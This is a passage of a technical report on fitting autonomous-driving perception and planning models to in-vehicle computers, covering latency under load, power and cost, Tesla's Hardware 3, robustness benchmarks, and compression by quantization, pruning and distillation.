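A timing on an otherwise idle computer is a best case, because a model running in a vehicle shares memory and other resources with other programs. Alpamayo 1.5 needs about 32 GB of memory to generate six candidate trajectories, and the unmodified model failed to run on graphics cards with 24 GB. The car version of Thor has 64 GB, according to NVIDIA (2025), but all the programs on the computer share it.

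The programs also compete for processing time. Sharma and colleagues found that even a light extra load could push an Orin past a 100 ms limit. In *Driving Scenario Perception-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues recorded over 200 hours of driving by a test fleet whose cars ran many interdependent programs on one processor and one graphics card. Perception accounted for 74% of the computing delay, most of it from lidar. Several times, lidar results came so late that the car had to brake hard. On the newer Jetson Thor, developers can partly protect critical programs by dividing the graphics processor into isolated parts and reserving one for them, though each program then has less of the chip.

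Heat can also slow a computer. A chip that gets too hot lowers its clock speed to prevent damage, which is called throttling, so a model that meets its deadline in the first minute may miss it after an hour in the sun. NVIDIA specifies the in-vehicle version of its Thor development kit for temperatures up to 45 °C. Waymo connects its computer to the vehicle's liquid cooling to maintain full speed in the Phoenix heat. Power limits have a similar effect. The Jetson T5000 draws 40 to 130 watts (W), and a result measured at 130 W won't hold in a vehicle that can supply or cool only half that.

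A car without a human driver also needs a second computer in case the first one fails. Waymo builds its system as two independent halves that normally share the work, and either can take over if the other develops a fault. The models needed to keep driving, or at least to stop safely, therefore have to be sized to meet their deadlines on half the hardware.

A useful test runs for hours at the intended power setting, in the hottest conditions the vehicle must handle, with all other programs active and recordings of dense traffic as input. Engineers should then compare the slowest results with the deadline, and repeat the test with one computer switched off.

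Public benchmarks can narrow the choice of chip before that. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025) times three perception tasks on different computers: drawing boxes around objects in an image, labelling every pixel, and detecting objects in three dimensions with a small version of BEVFormer. Its organisers at MLCommons use latency as the main measure. None of the three models generates tokens, so the results are of little use for predicting how a chip would run Alpamayo.

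### The computers in current vehicles

Waymo's onboard computer, which the company described in August 2026, uses custom chips to process raw data from lidar, radar and 13 cameras. These chips provide over 1,000 TOPS, not counting the system's general-purpose and graphics processors. Waymo says its computing power has grown twentyfold in eight years. The company doesn't give the memory bandwidth or power consumption, so outsiders can't estimate which models the system could run.

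The computers NVIDIA sells to many carmakers went from 24 trillion operations per second (TOPS) in 2016 to 1,000 TOPS in 2024 with Thor. The Thor figure probably assumes a sparse network, since the robotics version reaches a similar speed with 8-bit numbers only when the network is sparse.

Liu (2026) reports in *Smart-driving chips* that several Chinese carmakers now design their own chips to depend less on suppliers. Li Auto's M100 has 1,280 TOPS, and BYD combines three of its Xuanji A3 chips for more than 2,100 TOPS. Nio has introduced the NX9031, and Xpeng is developing the Turing. Li Auto says the M100 achieves 82% utilisation, meaning it keeps most of its arithmetic units busy. That figure can apply only to models that do a lot of arithmetic per byte read from memory, not to those that generate tokens one at a time.

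In results collected by the benchmark site Wizwand, the speed difference between two chips varied with the network they ran. The M100 ran a complete driving model at 30 frames a second, against 7.9 for a version of Thor, which made it 3.8 times as fast. On individual parts of the model it was between 1.2 and 6.3 times as fast, a range that a single ratio of the chips' TOPS ratings could not have predicted. The site compiles results from elsewhere, so a buyer should repeat the test before relying on them.

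### Power, range and cost

NVIDIA lists the power of its Thor car development kit as 350 W. If an electric car uses 15 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per 100 km and averages 30 km/h in town, driving 100 km takes 3.3 hours. The computer uses almost 1.2 kWh in that time, which reduces the range by about 7%. If the car averages 100 km/h instead, the computer uses only 0.35 kWh and the range falls by about 2%. Robotaxis in slow city traffic are therefore affected most. A second computer and the cooling system add to the loss, while running the computer below its rated power reduces it.

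A faster chip can use more energy than a slower one, even though it finishes sooner. In the rover example, the RTX 5090 draws up to 575 W for 108 ms, or 62 joules per pass. Thor draws 130 W for 340 ms, or 44 joules, but it may miss the deadline.

*Data Centers on Wheels* (Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman, 2023) considers a billion self-driving vehicles that each drive for an hour a day with an 840 W computer. These computers would use about 307 billion kWh a year, and the paper estimates that they would cause roughly as much greenhouse gas as all the world's data centres did at the time. The comparison predates much of the recent growth in AI data centres, but the energy figure depends only on the fleet's size, the driving time and the computers' power.

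The chip itself is a modest part of a car's price. TechRepublic's *Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor 'Robot Brain' Is Now Available* gives launch prices of $2,999 for the T5000 and $1,999 for a slower version. A carmaker must also add cooling, wiring, safety testing and often a duplicate chip, and pay for all of it in every car, even if the owner rarely uses the driving software.

### Hardware outlived by its models: Tesla's Hardware 3

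Tesla put its Hardware 3 computer in cars from early 2019 to early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026). The company told buyers that these cars had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves, and some customers paid up to $15,000 for the software (Electrek, 2026). In April 2026, chief executive Elon Musk told investors that Hardware 3 could not run the software version that drives without supervision.

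In remarks quoted in Tesla North's *Tesla Confirms HW3 Lacks Unsupervised FSD Capability* (2026), Musk called memory bandwidth "the choke point" and said Hardware 3 had an eighth as much as its successor, Hardware 4. By the roofline method, a step that takes 50 ms on Hardware 4 would take 400 ms on Hardware 3 if memory bandwidth limits it on both computers. Better code can't remove that difference, so Tesla would have to make the model read less data, usually by making it smaller.

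The older cars can still run smaller models for driver assistance, with a person watching the road. Tesla planned a reduced version of its software for them, v14 Lite, due by the end of June 2026 according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla HW3 vehicles can't achieve Unsupervised FSD* (2026). Musk said about 4 million cars would need new cameras as well as new computers to drive unsupervised (Quartz, 2026). Offloading could make up for a slow computer, but it can't recover detail that the cameras didn't capture.

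Musk offered discounted trade-ins or a replacement computer to owners who had bought the software. In July, Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD* (2026) reported that the company had still not committed to a way to upgrade the cars, the oldest of which were by then seven years old.

Tesla has also kept revising its newer computer, Hardware 4 (AI4). Its successor, AI4.5, appears to use three chips instead of two, and the company has announced AI4 Plus for 2027. Ro (2026), in *Tesla admits HW3 isn't enough for FSD*, reports that the next version will double the memory of each chip from 16 to 32 GB. That leaves room for a model twice as large, but if the car has to read the whole model for every result, each result will take twice as long unless memory bandwidth also doubles.

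## Testing what a more complex model adds to safety

A higher benchmark score doesn't prove that a more complex model makes a car safer. Developers can use extra computing to run a larger network, process sharper images or more past frames, add more types of sensor, or run several models together to show where they disagree. They then have to check whether the improvement holds in fog, in darkness and with broken sensors, and whether it changes what the car does.

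### How robustness tests work

Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy in bad weather, with faulty sensors, on rare objects or under attack. Researchers usually test it by using software to degrade the recordings in a standard dataset, for example by adding fog. The objects stay where they were, so the original labels still apply.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, tested 34 lidar models this way, simulating fog, snow, wet ground, motion blur, missing beams, interference from other lidars, weak echoes from dark vehicles and a switch to a sparser sensor, each at three levels of severity. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, tested 30 camera models and three that combine cameras with lidar under eight conditions, including darkness, snow, motion blur and lost cameras. At the hardest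 level of the lost-camera test, five of the car's six cameras deliver nothing.

Both benchmarks report two figures for each fault. With NDS as the accuracy score and sums over the three levels, they are

corruption error = Σ (1 − NDS) / Σ (1 − NDS of a baseline model)

resilience rate = Σ NDS / (3 × NDS on clean data)

Corruption error compares a model with another model, while the resilience rate is the model's score on corrupted data divided by its own score on clean data. BEVFormer, for example, scores 0.517 on clean data and averages 0.186 in simulated snow, so its resilience rate for snow is 36%.

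A third benchmark from 2023 covers 27 faults in cameras and lidar, according to the review *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024). All three benchmarks include a dataset called nuScenes-C, but the faults in it differ from one benchmark to another. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) warns that severity levels and scoring software also differ, so a buyer should compare only models that one team has tested in the same way.

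### A larger network

In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Waymo detectors of different sizes on up to 50 million driving examples. They made the main part of the network wider and deeper, so the computing per frame grows roughly with the number of parameters. They tested the models on the Waymo Open Dataset, using a version of average precision that also rewards correct headings. The score rose from 47.8 with 25 million parameters to 71.5 with 96 million and 78.3 with 483 million.

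The first of these jumps probably exaggerates the benefit of a larger model. The smallest model uses the layout of SWFormer, an earlier detector, but it scored 46.2 for pedestrians, while the original SWFormer scored 64.9. The smallest model's training must therefore have suited it badly.

Better training also raised the score more than the last increase in model size. Pre-training on the large dataset and then on 600,000 human-labelled examples raised the 96-million-parameter model from 66.8 to 75.7, a gain of 8.9 points with no extra computing in the vehicle. Going from 96 to 483 million parameters added 6.8 points.

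The case for the largest model is stronger for unusual objects. On Waymo's own recordings of things like strollers, animals and traffic cones, increasing the model from 96 to 483 million parameters improved mAP by 7.9%, compared with 5.5% for the previous increase in size. In a test of rare and hard cases, the largest model made 25% fewer errors. This improvement could matter a great deal for safety, even though it would barely change an average dominated by ordinary cars.

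### Whether larger models keep more of their accuracy

Xie and colleagues' results can be used to compare larger and smaller versions of the same model. The last column is the clean score multiplied by the average resilience rate.

| Model | Clean NDS | Share kept (%) | NDS on degraded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 | 0.377 | 51.8 | 0.195 |
| BEVDet, ResNet-101 | 0.388 | 53.1 | 0.206 |
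| BEVerse, tiny | 0.467 | 48.6 | 0.227 |
| BEVerse, small | 0.495 | 49.6 | 0.245 |
| BEVFormer, small | 0.479 | 59.1 | 0.283 |
| BEVFormer, base | 0.517 | 60.4 | 0.313 |
| DETR3D | 0.422 | 70.8 | 0.299 |
| Sparse4D | 0.544 | 55.0 | 0.299 |

On average, each larger version keeps only about one percentage point more of its score than the smaller one when the data is degraded. It does better on degraded data mainly because it scores higher on clean data. *RoboBEV* (2023), the first version of the benchmark, reached the same conclusion about larger backbones. The differences are bigger for some types of degradation. In darkness, the larger BEVerse kept 23% of its score and the smaller one 13%, but when frames were missing, the larger one kept 50% and the smaller one 65%.

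A model that scores higher than a different design on clean data may do no better on degraded data. Sparse4D beats DETR3D by 0.12 on clean data, but the two are level on degraded data. Kong and colleagues compared lidar models and found that resilience stayed flat or fell as clean accuracy rose. Deepening one of these models, MinkUNet, from 18 to 34 layers cut corruption error by about 4% on two datasets but did not help on a third.

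*MambaFusion* (2026) shows that a more accurate model doesn't have to be more fragile. This camera–lidar model has an mAP of 74.9 on clean data and 68.5 under 20 types of fault, so it keeps 91% of its score. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports a light model that starts lower, at about 69.8, and keeps 90%. A buyer still can't infer a model's robustness from its score on clean data.

Training on degraded data has a much larger effect than adding layers. When Xie and colleagues trained BEVFormer this way, the share of its clean-data score that it kept on degraded data rose from 60% to 74%, with almost no loss on clean data. Part of that gain comes from training on the same faults that appear in the test. In a test on real night recordings, a detector trained only on daytime images scored 0.085, compared with 0.387 by day. Adding simulated faults to the training raised the night score only to 0.125.

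Small models benefit from such training too. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports slimmed lidar detectors that came within 0.74 points of full-size ones on degraded data when both were trained on a mixture of clean and degraded scans. A developer should therefore retrain the existing model before concluding that only a larger one will work in fog.

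### Higher resolution and more past frames

A distant pedestrian may cover only a few pixels, and shrinking the image to reduce computation can erase the pedestrian. The detector's computation is proportional to the number of pixels, so doubling the image's width and height quadruples it.

Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, measured how resolution affects braking. They ran the detector YOLOv8s on front-camera images from three datasets and passed the results to a simple braking controller. The F1 score in the table combines the share of the system's braking episodes that were necessary with the share of necessary braking episodes that it carried out.

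| Image width (pixels) | Billion operations per frame | Braking F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 16 | 52.7 |
| 512 | 28 | 57.8 |
| 640 | 38 | 61.4 |
| 960 | 65 | 60.6 |
| 1,280 | 99 | 60.0 |
| Full camera resolution | 190 | 61.6 |

Above 640 pixels, five times as much computing added 0.2 points. The detector was trained on COCO photographs, most of which are about 640 pixels wide, so one trained on larger images might gain more from higher resolution. Resolution also matters more for distant objects. On nuScenes, the 512-pixel system made the same decision as the 960-pixel one in 92.5% of frames when the decisive object was within 20 metres, but in only 82.7% when it was 40 to 60 metres away.

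The researchers also found a way to use high resolution with less computation. Their system first runs the detector on a 320-pixel image. It then places imaginary objects at different points on the road to find where they would make the controller brake harder. It examines those places at high resolution, along with any detected objects that the current decision depends on. This scored 64.4% with only 19 billion operations. However, the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The system braked in 64.8% of the episodes where braking was necessary, slightly below the 67.4% at full resolution.

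Past frames help a model estimate speed and remember objects that are temporarily hidden. A system can often store features from earlier frames instead of recomputing them, so using past frames mainly requires memory and the computation to combine those features. In the STELLAR study, going from two frames to four raised the score from 73.3 to 75.7, but going to eight added only 0.7 points and slightly reduced accuracy for cyclists.

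A longer memory can help more when a sensor fails. Xie and colleagues tested three versions of SOLOFusion, and the one that combined short- and long-term history kept 71% of its score when cameras were missing, compared with 65% for versions with only one of the two. Not every model with a memory showed this benefit, and errors built up when several damaged frames arrived in a row.

### More types of sensor

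Each added sensor type needs its own network to extract features before the model can combine them. If the car already has lidar, the benefit of another sensor may be small in good conditions. Adding cameras to the 96-million-parameter STELLAR model raised its score from 74.9 to 75.7, and a map of surfaces from earlier recordings raised it to 76.1.

Bad weather makes the difference much larger. In the *MambaFusion* tests with simulated snow, two camera-only models scored below 6 mAP, the best lidar-only model scored 55.9, and MambaFusion, which uses both sensors, scored 65.2. In fog, the best lidar-only model scored 43.8 and MambaFusion scored 66.5.

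A model that combines two sensors can perform poorly when one fails, even if the other still works. Xie and colleagues tested BEVFusion with lidar data from only a 90-degree sector ahead of the car. Its mAP fell from 0.685 to 0.079, although a version trained on cameras alone scored 0.356. The combined model relied so heavily on lidar that it could barely use its working cameras. Losing the cameras reduced its accuracy much less, but with dark images it scored 0.679 NDS, below the 0.693 of a lidar-only version.

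One way to prepare for sensor failure is to remove a sensor at random during training, as *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) does. Another is to keep a camera-only model ready on the vehicle, which takes extra memory. Tests should include simultaneous faults, since the six fusion models in *MSC-Bench* (2025) lost the most performance when camera and lidar faults occurred together.

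### Ensembles and uncertainty

The confidence score a detector gives each box mostly reflects whether the object is, for example, a pedestrian, and not whether the box might be a metre out of place. An ensemble estimates this position uncertainty by running several separately trained models on the same frame. The position is probably reliable if their boxes coincide, and if they are scattered, the planner can leave more room or slow down.

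Computing and memory needs grow in proportion to the number of networks in an ensemble, and about five are enough, according to *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020). This load is manageable for very small networks. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports 2.5 ms per image for five models of 4.7 megabytes each. Disagreement among these models predicted driving failures better than two other monitoring methods did.

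In *GroupEnsemble*, Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026) looked for a less computationally demanding method for larger detectors. Their detector uses a set of learned queries, each of which searches the image features for an object. Training already produces five such sets, and developers normally discard four. GroupEnsemble runs all five in parallel through one network and compares the results. It can also switch off random parts of the network for each set to make the results more varied.

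| Method | mAP, clear | mAP, fog | Uncertainty score, clear | Uncertainty score, fog | Decoder time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 37.8 | 26.1 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.7 |
| Ensemble of five | 38.8 | 26.4 | 19.3 | 17.5 | 53.4 |
| Five query sets with random switching | 39.2 | 26.6 | 21.4 | 19.1 | 18.4 |

The uncertainty score rewards both correct detections and accurate estimates of their error. The times cover only the last part of the network, because all the methods shared the part that processes the image. Five fully separate models would also repeat the image processing.

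None of the methods recovered much of the accuracy lost in fog, so an ensemble is a poor way to find more pedestrians. Its value depends on a planner that responds sensibly when the models' boxes disagree. Disagreement gives no warning of a pedestrian that all five models miss.

### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can calculate small changes to an image, or add false points to a lidar scan, that make a detector miss or misplace objects. How well a model resists these attacks depends partly on its design. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (Xie and Li, 2023) found that bird's-eye-view models withstood attacks on object positions better than other camera models, and that using past frames reduced the damage unless the attacker had altered those too. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that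 lidar models that group points into vertical columns resisted small shifts of the points but were vulnerable to added ones. Denser scans made little difference, so a more expensive lidar would not solve the problem.

The usual defence is adversarial training. At each step, the developer searches for changes to the data that fool the current model, then trains the model on the altered data. The search takes several extra passes through the network, so training requires much more computation. The finished model runs as fast as before but is less accurate on ordinary data. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) cites a fast version of the method that gave image classifiers 44% accuracy under attack but only 65% on unaltered pictures. *Adv3D* (2023) reduces the computation by pasting ready-made adversarial objects into 30% of the training images instead of searching for new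 changes at each step.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the planned path

Average precision ignores how much an error matters for driving. Planning KL-divergence (PKL), which *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced, instead measures how much the detector's errors change the car's plan. A planner predicts where the car will be at several future moments, once from the true objects and once from the detected ones. PKL adds up the differences between the two predictions:

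PKL = Σ D_KL( p(position | true objects) ‖ p(position | detected objects) )

D_KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and is zero when they are identical. Suppose that, given the true objects, the planner assigns a 90% probability to having stopped before a crossing at one future moment. If the detector misses a child on the crossing and the probability drops to 10%, the error contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If it misses a distant parked car and the probability drops only to 89%, the error contributes about 0.0005.

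The result depends on the planner, since a detector that misses every pedestrian would score perfectly with a planner that ignores pedestrians. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore advises validating the planner first and comparing scores only if they come from the same planner. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead calculates how hard the car would have to brake or steer because of each error. It scores needless braking for a false object separately from emergency braking for a missed one, since a developer would fix the two errors differently.

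### Whether better perception prevents collisions

In a closed-loop test, the car's decisions change what happens next, so an error can lead to a crash or turn out to be harmless. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 lidar detectors in the same driving system, each on 36 busy routes in the CARLA simulator. Detectors with better mAP and NDS had fewer collisions, with both correlations at about 0.90. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised the correlation to 0.955. Surprisingly, a score based on how far the planned path shifted had a lower correlation, 0.77, though this score was not PKL.

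This supports using ordinary scores to reject poor detectors, especially since the scores took four minutes to calculate and the driving test took three days. It is weaker evidence for choosing a slightly better detector, because the 16 models were eight designs, each saved halfway through training and at the end, so the set probably included some clearly inferior ones. All 16 also used the same planner.

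Scores for complete driving systems have a similar problem near the top of the scale. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight methods on recorded data and in simulation. The score for avoiding collisions on recorded data correlated at only 0.45 with driving quality in the simulator, because most methods already scored close to the maximum.

Many perception errors have no consequences. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) examined 1,200 simulation runs of Baidu's Apollo software, generated to expose perception errors. Eleven runs ended in a collision, an unnecessary stop or the wrong destination. In one, Apollo hit a pedestrian half a second after detecting them.

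Better processing can matter more under severe conditions. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested driving models that adjusted themselves to heavy camera noise while in use. With this adjustment, one of the models, TransFuser++, had collisions on four of ten routes instead of seven. Ten routes is a small sample, and where the researchers had tried several settings, they reported the one with the best driving score.

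Pham Cong and colleagues tested image resolution in closed loop on 155 CARLA routes, running each route three times. Raising the resolution from 512 to 960 pixels nearly quadrupled the pixel count, but the car still braked hard unnecessarily about four times per run. Preventable collisions occurred in 1.5% of runs at 320 pixels, 1.7% at 512 and 1.1% at 960. With the selective method, they occurred in 0.4% of runs, and unnecessary hard braking fell to about three times per run.

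Those percentages correspond to about seven, eight, five and two collisions in 465 runs, so chance could explain much of the difference between resolutions. An engineer would need about 12,600 independent runs with each model to have an 80% chance of confirming a real drop from 1.5% to 1.1%. Missed and needless braking happen more often, so counting them can show a difference between two models in far fewer runs. The test also has to include each model's delay, because a late result can cancel the benefit of earlier detection, as it did in the braking tests by Sharma and colleagues.

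## Shrinking a model to fit the vehicle

When a model runs too slowly on the vehicle's computer, engineers can often speed it up enough to avoid offloading. They usually start by compiling it for the chip, which leaves its results essentially unchanged. They can then use fewer bits for its numbers, remove parts of it, train a smaller model to imitate it, or skip work that the scene doesn't require. These later steps can change what the model detects, so each one needs new tests.

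### Compiling for the chip

A compiler such as NVIDIA's TensorRT turns a trained network into a program for a particular chip. It merges neighbouring operations so that the chip accesses memory less often, then tries several routines for each layer and keeps the fastest. Engineers can also record the sequence of tasks and replay it, as in *AUGUstus*.

Steps like these cut the time for one pass of Alpamayo 1.5 from 717 to 513 ms in tests by Li and colleagues. Image encoding time fell from 87 to 41 ms, reasoning time from 272 to 171 ms and the time for the trajectory steps from 193 to 114 ms. These three stages got faster because they consist of many small tasks. Processing the prompt got no faster because it consists mainly of large matrix multiplications that already keep the chip busy.

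The speedup from shrinking a model is hard to predict from the network alone. *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition* (2026) timed small detectors on a Jetson AGX Orin and found that latency did not follow the number of operations. Switching to 8-bit numbers helped with only one of the two ways of specifying them in TensorRT. The Orin's separate accelerator was faster than its graphics processor for the two smallest detectors, but not for a larger one.

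### Quantization

Quantization stores and computes a network's numbers with fewer bits. The usual rule for 8 bits divides each number x by a step size s, rounds the result to a whole number and limits it to the range that 8 bits can hold:

x_q = clamp(round(x / s), −128, 127), with s = max|x| / 127

Multiplying x_q by s gives an approximation of x. Engineers find max|x| for each layer by running sample frames through the network, a step called calibration.

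Suppose the largest value in a layer is 6.35, so the step size s is 0.05. A value of 1.23 becomes 24.6, which rounds to 25 and stands for 1.25, an error of 0.02. If one sample frame contains an extreme value of 127, s rises to 1, so 1.23 becomes 1 and every value below 0.5 becomes zero. Without that frame in the sample, s stays at 0.05. An extreme value on the road would be cut to 6.35, but ordinary values would keep their precision.

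Lidar data contains many such extremes. Fuengfusin, Yoneda and Suganuma (2026), in *Mixed Precision PointPillars for Efficient 3D Object Detection with TensorRT*, found that calibrating a lidar detector with four frames instead of 4,096 raised its mAP by almost 24 points. They also converted one layer at a time to 8 bits to find which layers reduced accuracy most when converted, and kept those at 16 bits. The table shows average precision on KITTI, a German driving dataset, for objects of moderate difficulty. "Retrained" means that the network was trained with simulated rounding so that it could adapt.

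| Version of PointPillars | Cars | Cyclists | Pedestrians | Time on Jetson Orin (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 78.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 32.9 |
| 16-bit | 78.5 | 64.7 | 50.5 | 18.3 |
| 8-bit | 37.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 14.8 |
| 8-bit, retrained | 72.3 | 56.8 | 45.6 | 14.8 |
| 8-bit, first layer 16-bit | 74.7 | 61.5 | 47.9 | 14.3 |
| 8-bit, three layers 16-bit, retrained | 78.6 | 64.0 | 50.8 | 18.4 |

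The paper's headline speed-up of 2.5 times compares the fifth version with the 32-bit one on a desktop card. On the Orin, using 16-bit numbers alone makes the detector 1.8 times as fast with almost no loss of accuracy. The version with three 16-bit layers is no faster, because converting between formats takes time. Keeping only the first layer at 16 bits saves another 4 ms but lowers mAP by about three points, so it is worth doing only if the detector would otherwise miss its deadline.

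Quantization can also fail completely. Some newer detectors, including YOLOv10, output box coordinates and confidence scores in a single block of numbers, which is quantized with one step size. If the coordinates run up to 640 pixels, the step size is about 5, and every confidence score rounds to zero because none is above 1. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) reports that a quantized detector for measuring cucumbers returned no detections for this reason, and that better calibration couldn't fix it. Giving the scores their own step size should avoid the problem.

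Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, so a model that generates tokens has less data to read from memory for each token. Li and colleagues stored the weights of Alpamayo's language model with 4 bits and used 8 bits for the values passing between layers, which also speeds up the arithmetic for images and prompts. They left the trajectory part at 16 bits because it is the most sensitive to rounding. Memory use fell from about 32 to 18 GB. With all their other changes already in place, quantization shortened a pass from 176 to 151 ms without increasing the error in the predicted path.

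### Pruning

Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least. The simplest method sets individual weights to zero, but an ordinary chip still takes time to multiply by them. In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, zeroing weights cut the running time of the lidar detector PointRCNN only from 48 to 47 ms on a desktop card, while its score for cars fell from 80.7 to 62.8. Making the layers about 30% narrower and processing fewer lidar points cut the time to 38 ms and memory use by more than half, with a score of 80.0.

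To choose whole units for removal, engineers can estimate each unit's importance from its effect on the training loss L. They imagine a switch α on the unit's output, set to 1 when the unit is on, and calculate how quickly the loss changes as α moves towards 0:

importance = average over sample clips of |∂L / ∂α|

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, applied this to Alpamayo 1.5, which has one loss for its written reasoning and another for its trajectory. In the later layers, the two losses often ranked different units highest, so the researchers ranked every unit by both losses and kept it if either rank was high. They used 100 driving clips to calculate the ranks and did not retrain the model afterwards.

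The table compares their method with two earlier ones. Path error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of six predicted paths. The last column shows results on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes.

| Version | Parameters removed (%) | Path error (m) | Simulated driving score | Accepted answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 73.2 |
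| LLM-Pruner | 24 | 1.45 | 0.81 | 44.8 |
| Týr-the-Pruner | 24 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 34.2 |
| Both ranks | 24 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 68.8 |
| Both ranks | 30 | 1.24 | 0.87 | 47.4 |

A model that answers "yes" to every question scores 37.6%, so the earlier methods left the model with little scene understanding. The model pruned with Týr-the-Pruner, for example, reported no traffic light where there was a green one. Yet every pruned version in the table drove better in simulation than the original. The version with the highest driving score had a path error almost 50% larger than the original's. The driving scores come from 150 scenes. A model that no longer recognises a traffic light can still do well in scenes where the light doesn't affect what the car should do.

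Kim and colleagues also removed about 94% of the channels in one type of layer in the trajectory part of the model, bringing the total cut in parameters to 39%. Path error stayed at 0.95 metres, whereas removing the same number of channels at random raised it to 3.5 metres. Peak memory fell by 37%, but the time for a full pass fell by only 27%, from 1,342 to 978 ms, which is still far from a 100 ms deadline on that hardware.

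Smaller detectors can sometimes lose most of their parameters without losing accuracy. *Visual Detector Compression via Location-Aware Discriminant Analysis* (2025) removed 65 to 70% of the parameters from three camera detectors, and their mAP on KITTI rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points. On COCO, the same method could remove fewer parameters before accuracy fell, probably because COCO has far more classes.

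### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. A human label identifies an object only as a pedestrian, while the teacher might assign a 70% probability to pedestrian and 25% to cyclist, from which the student learns that the two look alike in this case. Early methods used only these outputs. *RT-VLA* (2026) describes how later methods also trained the student to match the teacher's intermediate features, or used a teacher with privileged information that the student would have to infer from camera images.

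This is a form of abstraction, which means replacing a detailed model with a smaller one that keeps what the driving task needs. The large model runs in the cloud before the drive, so the car needs no connection. But the car can't use the large model when it meets something the smaller one never learned to handle.

Gu, Cavagnero and Dubbelman (2026), in *Orion-Lite*, distilled ORION, a driving model in which a language model with 7 billion parameters turns image features into a planning vector, a list of numbers from which another part generates the path. They replaced the language model with a network of 0.1 billion parameters and trained it with two losses:

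L_total = L_driving + (1/C) × Σ |student_i − teacher_i|

The second term averages the differences between the student's and teacher's planning vectors across their C numbers. L_driving compares the student's path with the recorded one and penalises collisions and leaving the road.

On a workstation card, latency fell from 806 to 267 ms and memory use from 31 to 8 GB. In closed-loop tests in CARLA, the driving score rose from 77.7 to 80.6, and the share of routes completed successfully rose from 54.6% to 55.5%. The driving score was 73.9 with only the driving loss and 76.0 with only the imitation loss.

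The student probably drives only about as well as its teacher. Its higher success rate amounts to two more routes out of 220. The paper also gives a second score, 77.4, for what appears to be the same student trained without imitation. That is 3.5 points above the first score, a larger gap than the student's lead over its teacher. The student also drove less smoothly, with a comfort score of 10.3 against the teacher's 17.4.

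The student also kept the teacher's image encoder, which was trained alongside the language model and now takes up most of the running time. With a general-purpose encoder and no imitation loss, the student scored only 72.4, even after the researchers trained that encoder on driving. So the language model seems to have helped during training, even though the car can drive without it.

### Large teachers at Waymo and NVIDIA

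Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes teacher models that are too big to run in a vehicle in real time. The company distils them into smaller students for its cars, and gives the onboard system the same overall structure as the large model to make distillation more effective. It also distils separate students that simulate traffic and evaluate recorded drives. In the car, a separate validation layer checks the student's proposed paths. Waymo (2026) describes its teacher-student models as a way to use onboard computing efficiently. The company also designed its chips, sensors and algorithms together, which it says improved quantization, among other things.

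NVIDIA releases open models that other developers can use as teachers. One of them, Alpamayo 2 Super, has about 30 billion parameters and runs in the cloud. Developers can use it to label their own recordings, write out the reasoning for each driving decision and produce outputs for a student model to imitate. According to NVIDIA, they can then optimise the distilled models for production vehicles, and the licence allows them to sell the result. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* calls the Alpamayo models "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes", although NVIDIA runs the newer Alpamayo 2 Edge on its in-vehicle computer.

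These documents show that Waymo uses distillation and NVIDIA recommends it, but they don't report how much accuracy the students lose.

### Computation that varies with the scene

A network with early exits has extra output layers partway through, and it stops at the first output that has high enough confidence. Suppose an early exit takes 30 ms, the full network takes 120 ms, and 80% of frames exit early. The average is 48 ms, but one frame in five still takes 120 ms and misses a 100 ms deadline. These are likely to be the difficult frames, such as those showing crowded junctions. Early exits save energy and free the chip for other programs, but the full network must still meet the deadline.

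A car can also skip frames or parts of the image. Processing every second frame halves the work, but at ten frames a second it can delay the first detection of a pedestrian by 100 ms. The selective high-resolution method by Pham Cong and colleagues can miss an object if its first, coarse pass over the scene is misleading.

Reusing earlier results is less risky if the developer trains the model for it. Alpamayo 1.5 takes four frames from each of four cameras, and three of the four frames from each camera were already in the previous input. Li and colleagues stored the features from those frames and processed only the new ones, which cut the time for image encoding and prompt processing from 229 to 72 ms. Before retraining, the error of a single predicted path grew by about 0.3 metres because the stored features no longer matched their new context exactly. Retraining only the trajectory part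 removed almost all of this increase, while retraining only the language model made the error much worse.

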